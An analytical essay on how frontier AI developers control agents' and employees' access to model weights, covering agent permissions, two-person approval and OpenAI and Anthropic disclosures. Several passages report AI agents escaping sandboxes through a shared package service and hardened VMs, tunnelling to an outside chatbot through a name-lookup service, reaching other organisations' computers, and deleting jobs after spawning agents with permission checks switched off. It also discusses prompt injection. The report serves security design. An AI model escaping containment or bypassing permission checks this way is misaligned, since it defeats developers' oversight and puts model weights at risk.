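An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as editing a file or submitting a job. Agents may now be the largest group of privilege holders at a frontier developer. Anthropic disclosed in its amended stock market filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界. Anthropic also reported in the filing that the daily amount of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

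Research is less automated than coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic made the estimate by having Claude models rate about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July records.

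These numbers measure work rather than permissions. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as part of engineering a model, and an agent needs some of an engineer's access to do much of either.

### Why agents are hard to rank

Reviewers can list the access a converter needs because its code determines what it does, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and they leave the question open. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, points out that cluster controllers don't get full administrator rights by default and argues that a model's tools shouldn't either.

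NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential. The agents that took over OpenAI's shared package service during security tests gained access similarly. An agent's privilege tier should therefore depend on everything its identity and machine can reach, including forgotten credentials, rather than on what it is instructed to do.

It is also harder to say who can alter an agent. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them. An agent that reads web pages or outside bug reports gives whoever wrote them some chance of directing it. That is much weaker than permission to edit the agent. But Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available defences against prompt injection insufficient when the attacker is sophisticated, so a developer worried about attacks by states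 can't assume that injected instructions will fail. The safest rule is that an agent which reads text from outside the company should have no path to sensitive weights.

### Acting as the user, acting separately, or proposing

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whom the log names | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts as its user | Everything the user can | The user | Far more access than most tasks need |
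| Agent has its own narrower identity | What the task needs, and no more than the user can reach | The agent and the user | Someone has to define each task's permissions |
| Agent proposes and a person approves | Only what it needs to prepare the proposal | The approver, and ideally the agent | People stop reading the requests |

Agents often act as their users because this requires no setup. For example, a researcher starts a coding agent on her laptop, and it runs under her account with her saved logins. NIST objects that the agent can then impersonate the user, and that the company can no longer tell whether the user or the agent took an action. If the researcher can load the newest model, the agent can also read its weights, even though she may have started it only to tidy up a chart.

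NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. The permissions should be

agent's permissions = what the user may do ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions on both lists. If a researcher can read four models and edit three repositories, an agent fixing a bug in one repository can edit only that repository and can't read any of the models. The system should recheck the user's permissions during the task, so that the agent loses access when its user does. An agent that starts other agents should give them the same permissions it has or fewer. If it can start an agent with a more privileged identity, it belongs in that agent's tier.

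With the last arrangement, the agent can prepare a change or a job but can't carry it out. This works well for rare, serious actions such as copying a checkpoint, but not for everything an agent does. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 alone. If people had to approve one in 10,000 of them, at two minutes each, the approvals would occupy about 20 people full time. NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. One remedy it mentions is to approve a whole plan in advance instead of each step.

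Approval also protects less than it appears to when an agent proposes code. If a researcher runs the code without reading it, it runs with her access, whatever the agent's own permissions are. The agent can then act with her access through its code, as can an outside contributor to a shared library that her jobs load.

The best default for an AI developer is to give an agent an identity with fewer privileges than its user has. The agent should also need approval to copy weights, grant access, or change the rules that restrict either action. Letting an agent act as its user is reasonable only if the user can't read weights and has no administrative power.

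### Where the guidance stands

Official advice is similar but gives little detail. The trade site Enterprise Security Tech reports on security guidance that also recommends a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges for every agent. A commentator quoted there would also assign each agent a human owner to approve which systems it can access.

In its concept paper, NIST suggests building on existing standards. SPIFFE can identify the agent, OAuth can grant it limited access on a user's behalf, and SCIM can create and remove its accounts. One of the paper's three possible test cases is agents that develop and deploy software, which is close to an AI developer's situation.

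The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE summarizes them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence), and is still asking for more. The planned practice guide, with worked examples built in NIST's laboratories, has not been written yet, so developers who give agents access today have to design the details themselves.

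### Who is the second person?

Two-person approval is designed for changes written by people, so giving agents their own identities can create a loophole. If a researcher tells an agent to write a change and then approves it herself, the system records two accounts, but only one person has taken part. The system has to record who gave the agent its task and refuse that person's approval.

| Who produced the change | Who approved it | People involved |
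|---|---|---|
| An agent, for a researcher | The same researcher | One |
| An agent, for a researcher | A colleague | Two |
| A researcher | An agent | One |
| An agent, for a researcher | Another agent | One |
| An agent running on a schedule | One engineer | One |
| An agent running on a schedule | Two engineers | Two |

Even the second row can overstate how much review the code gets, because if the researcher never read what the agent wrote, her colleague is the only person who has checked it. For code that can access model weights, the researcher should have to confirm that she has read the final version before it goes to the colleague.

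Letting a second agent give approval is a poor rule for model weights, though it could speed up the process and may be acceptable for a calendar. Two agents built on the same model are likely to miss the same things, and one person may be able to change the instructions of both. An attacker can also write code to mislead an AI reviewer, which Thiergart and colleagues list among the threats they expect.

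The draft's definition of dual authorisation requires "two authorized individuals", which most naturally means people. The draft also describes misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, although this version has no measures designed specifically for it. A company that takes this threat seriously can't count a model as the independent check on a human insider or on another copy of the same model.

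The amount of code makes two-person review difficult. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 45 times as many, a colleague who reads 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to review each day's work. Requiring two people to read everything would either stop the work or lead reviewers to approve code they hadn't read properly.

The company can still require a second person to approve changes to the small part of the code that controls access to the weights, such as shared training libraries, serving software, key-release rules and the definitions of agents' own permissions. Agents can review the rest, and can check the protected part for mistakes before people read it. An agent must not be able to move a file out of the protected part, because it could then change the file without that approval.

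## What have AI developers disclosed about who can reach their weights?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that more than one person has to approve access to sensitive model weights. Neither has published how many people have that access, or whether a researcher who loads a checkpoint follows the same rules as an administrator. Since August 2026, both companies have said more about what their models can access than about the people with access to the weights.

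### OpenAI's account of 2024

OpenAI's fullest public account of how employees get access dates from June 2024. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with Entra ID for logins and Kubernetes for running jobs. Requests for access go through AccessManager, a service OpenAI built itself:

1. An employee searches for a resource, and GPT-4 suggests a role that would give access to it.
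2. The request goes to the approvers that the policy for that role specifies.
3. If the resource is storage that holds model weights, more than one person has to approve.
4. The access expires after a set period unless the employee renews it.

The approvers decide whether to issue a grant but don't review each read, so the employee's jobs can presumably load the weights any number of times until the grant expires. This is workable for research, but how well it protects the weights depends on how long a grant lasts, which OpenAI does not disclose. OpenAI also does not say who can edit AccessManager's policies, which set the number of approvers.

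OpenAI's account covers most of the systems that someone would find by tracing access back from the weights: the identity service, the cluster's permissions, the key service and the pipelines that build the infrastructure. Because those pipelines can expose secrets, OpenAI limits who can create, open or start them. It also requires more than one person to approve a merge to the branch it deploys. OpenAI doesn't rank these systems or mention Microsoft's own staff.

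OpenAI blocked outbound data except to a list of approved destinations, which it kept short by using private connections to Azure services. Such a list limits where data can go but not how much can be sent, so an approved destination could in principle receive a whole model.

OpenAI also allowed exceptions, with compensating controls, because research needs change quickly. Exceptions are probably unavoidable, but outsiders can't tell how many people they cover. The list of protections for weights begins with "may include", which makes it a weak promise.

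### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out through a shared package service, which showed that a job with no internet connection could still reach the internet through another system. On 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for jobs that run untrusted code in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, though it didn't say whose.

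In its technical report on the incident, published eight days later, OpenAI added that it now wants to prevent a job, or a service that an intruder has taken over, from changing its own network boundary or opening a new route out. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits. In the control graph, this removes the arrow from the job to the network controls. As long as that arrow exists, everyone who can change the job's code is in effect a network administrator.

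OpenAI also checks approved connections for signs of theft and unusual volumes of data, which can catch some thefts that a list of approved destinations would miss. The company says it aims to leave even an intruder who controls an entire cluster with almost no way to send anything out.

By October, OpenAI had moved frontier training to offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of those environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences. It is better for the company to find such holes itself, but the results are a reason not to rely on any single layer of defence.

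OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups safeguards by whether a model is in research, in use by staff or open to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model in training to behave well.

One example in the report shows how long a response can take. On 20 September, an agent in training used a badly configured name-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the job. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry 1.1 terabytes in that time, more than the size of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, though the agent's route surely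 had far less bandwidth.

OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer about 4.4 gigabytes, or 0.6% of the same model. But Control Room is designed to stop a misbehaving model, and it doesn't protect against theft because a program can copy a checkpoint without the model producing any output.

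OpenAI has designed Control Room so that frontier models in research stop if Control Room itself fails. Whoever controls it can therefore halt the company's most important work, though that doesn't let them read a checkpoint. Control Room belongs in the highest tier if the company wants the tiers to protect ongoing research.

When OpenAI staff begin using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal Slack messages, source code and parts of the infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Employees who use its coding agent normally have to turn on a feature that checks risky actions and sends them back to the user. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do at this stage, and watches especially for attempts to send out confidential data. It has not said which of these agents, if any, run under an identity that can read weights.

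### Anthropic's controls and the insiders outside them

Anthropic grades its safeguards on its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It adopted ASL-3 in May 2025, and its published report on the change covers threat actors, access controls, monitoring and audits. The two most relevant measures here are a requirement that two people authorise access to weights and a limit on outbound bandwidth.

A bandwidth limit also restricts transfers to approved destinations, which OpenAI's 2024 list could not do. How much it helps depends on how low it is set, and Anthropic hasn't published its limit. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take six weeks at one gigabyte an hour, but only ten hours at 100 gigabytes an hour.

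The ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, also excludes employees who have permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The policy calls them "sophisticated insiders." The standard does cover "basic insiders," who have no permanent or temporary access to those systems.

"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. A new researcher who can request a checkpoint for one afternoon is therefore a sophisticated insider, and even a gifted hacker is a basic one if they work in the legal department. The exclusion covers every researcher who loads checkpoints and the administrators of the machines that hold them. ASL-3 is therefore not equivalent to RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to resist insiders.

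Anthropic still restricts these people directly by requiring two people to authorise access. The exclusion means that Anthropic doesn't claim its protections would stop one of them who was determined to steal a model.

The exclusion remained in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the six months to July. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 protections are aimed at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic holds that no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers.

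The appendix on weight security lists ten controls, which sort fairly easily by what they restrict:

| What it restricts | Controls |
|---|---|
| People | Two-person approval for access to weights; hardware security keys; hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts |
| Systems | Approved programs only; authorised devices only; separate network segments; limits on where cloud storage can be; no privileged operations from unapproved network locations |
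| Outbound data | Bandwidth limits |
| All of these | Central monitoring for unusual activity |

Anthropic's list of ten controls is good, and more specific than most. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the controls without identifying which six. If the six were chosen at random, there would be only a 13% chance that both two-person approval and the bandwidth limits are free of caveats. A caveat might be trivial, such as a short delay in enforcement, or it might exempt a whole cluster.

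Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect because it is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies. It also thinks that blocking other ways to exploit its models, such as training a copy on their answers, makes stealing the weights more attractive.

The August report also describes an incident that is more informative about privilege than the list. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's use of AI, so it had no record to check afterwards and learned of the agents only because jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake.

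New controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but Anthropic's monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of AI on sensitive clusters. Any list of people with access to those clusters should therefore also show whose agents are unmonitored.

The same report describes contractors at data-labelling companies who obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could query for about two weeks. Anthropic states that they never had access to the weights. This distinction is useful because short accounts of AI security incidents often don't separate query access from access to weights.

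The other large gap in disclosure concerns cloud companies. The earlier, February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that some models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service. It also mentions versions for national security work, whose users need at least a Secret clearance. That requirement describes who may query those models, not who administers the machines. One Anthropic employee has said in an online discussion that the ASL-3 standard should cover partner companies' staff who can touch the machines but aren't authorised to read weights. This was a personal understanding of the policy, so it is weaker evidence than a published commitment.

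### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends protection roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's SL3 limits how many people have each kind of access, but because the framework recommends only rough alignment, it does not commit Google DeepMind to those limits. Google DeepMind gives no headcount of its own.

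Meta's 2025 framework comes closest to specifying who would have access. Meta would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small, unspecified number of experts. xAI's 2025 framework instead describes the attacker xAI aims to stop, a motivated thief without a state's backing.

Companies promise different access restrictions in these frameworks, which makes the frameworks hard to compare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, but a company could do well in all four areas without disclosing how many of its employees can open a checkpoint.

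### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Companies therefore have to address insiders in some way, but they don't have to disclose how many people have access, which roles those people hold or what security level applies. They can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

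OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a separate framework under the EU's code of practice. In its two-page section on security, OpenAI says that it encrypts unreleased weights, logs access and requires approval from more than one person. It also says that it screens employees and contractors and restricts outbound connections by default.

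Under OpenAI's framework, only authorised staff can access weights through an interface, and OpenAI regularly reviews that access and caps its rate. This resembles RAND's permitted interfaces, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the cap, so a reader can't tell whether it would delay a theft by hours or years. OpenAI also doesn't say whether every researcher has to use the interface or some can still open the files.

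The framework cites outside audits under two general security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. These are useful evidence that a company manages security methodically, but a reader wouldn't necessarily learn from them whether 20 or 200 people can copy a checkpoint.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose a model to a foreign state and have no duty under this rule to report it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would include malicious changes to a covered model's weights and any unauthorised removal of them. This definition is clearly better because the harm from a stolen model may come long after the theft and be hard to trace to it.

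New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reports that the RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

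An auditor could see information the public can't, such as the list of people with access. But if the audit only tests whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Nearly any list would satisfy a promise to limit access to "authorised personnel", but an auditor could check a promise that no more than 50 people can read the newest model's weights.

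### How the disclosures answer the classification questions

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems control access to weights? | Named most of them in 2024, without ranking them | Lists types of control more than particular systems |
| Who can read the weights? | Authorised staff | Insiders with permanent or requested access |
| How many people is that? | No public figure | No public figure |
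| Can one person approve access alone? | No, for storage that holds weights | No |
| Do researchers and administrators follow the same rules? | One request service for researchers and developers | One category of insider covers both |
| How much data can leave? | No public figure | A bandwidth limit, with no public figure |

Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider is the closest thing to an official class for people who can read model weights. It depends on whether someone can reach the systems that process weights, regardless of job title, and it includes people who could request access but don't currently have it. Including them is right, because an intruder who takes over such a person's account can make the request too. Anthropic uses the category to mark the limit of what it promises, but could also use it to set stricter rules.

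OpenAI's 2024 account is more informative about systems. A reader can use it to draw a rough control graph from Entra ID to the storage accounts. The company has since rebuilt much of its research environment, so that graph may be badly out of date. Its newer statements describe the network in more detail but give less information about the people.

One reason for the shift is that the incidents of summer 2026 involved models getting out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also followed cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. Keeping a model off the internet also helps protect its weights, since a thief needs a way to send them out. It does much less to stop an administrator who can change the network rules or a technician who can carry a disk out.

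### Should companies disclose more?

Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy, because a spy could use a list of job titles to choose whom to recruit, and a thief who knew the exact bandwidth limit could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it. OpenAI presumably withheld its detection methods in 2024 for this reason. AI systems are now a concern too, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data, where a future model might learn about them.

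Secrecy works less well against insiders. In another 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it redacts text that could help with misuse, or that is commercially sensitive without enough public benefit, but shows the redacted text to its technical employees. If it treats the caveats on weight security the same way, many of the sophisticated insiders whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope can read them, and a state that recruits one of those employees can learn them too.

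Companies can also disclose failures without giving attackers a way in. Anthropic has admitted errors in its security processes while it was developing Mythos Preview, and said that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of such reports at first but now welcomes them, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He adds that his view assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst.

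Outside reviewers can test that assumption. Anthropic lets some of them read redacted text and asks whether the redactions are appropriate. It also gave unpublished material to the evaluation group METR for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR still concluded publicly that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. That review covered AI research, not weight security, but a reviewer could examine access lists in the same way.

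The number of people who can read the weights seems safe to publish, at least as a range. A spy can already find plausible targets from research papers and professional profiles, and learning that between 50 and 100 people have access would add little. A company could also say how many people can copy a whole checkpoint, and whether any of them can do it alone. It could publish the shortest time needed to transfer a model out of its network instead of its bandwidth limit. It can keep names, alarm thresholds and software versions secret.
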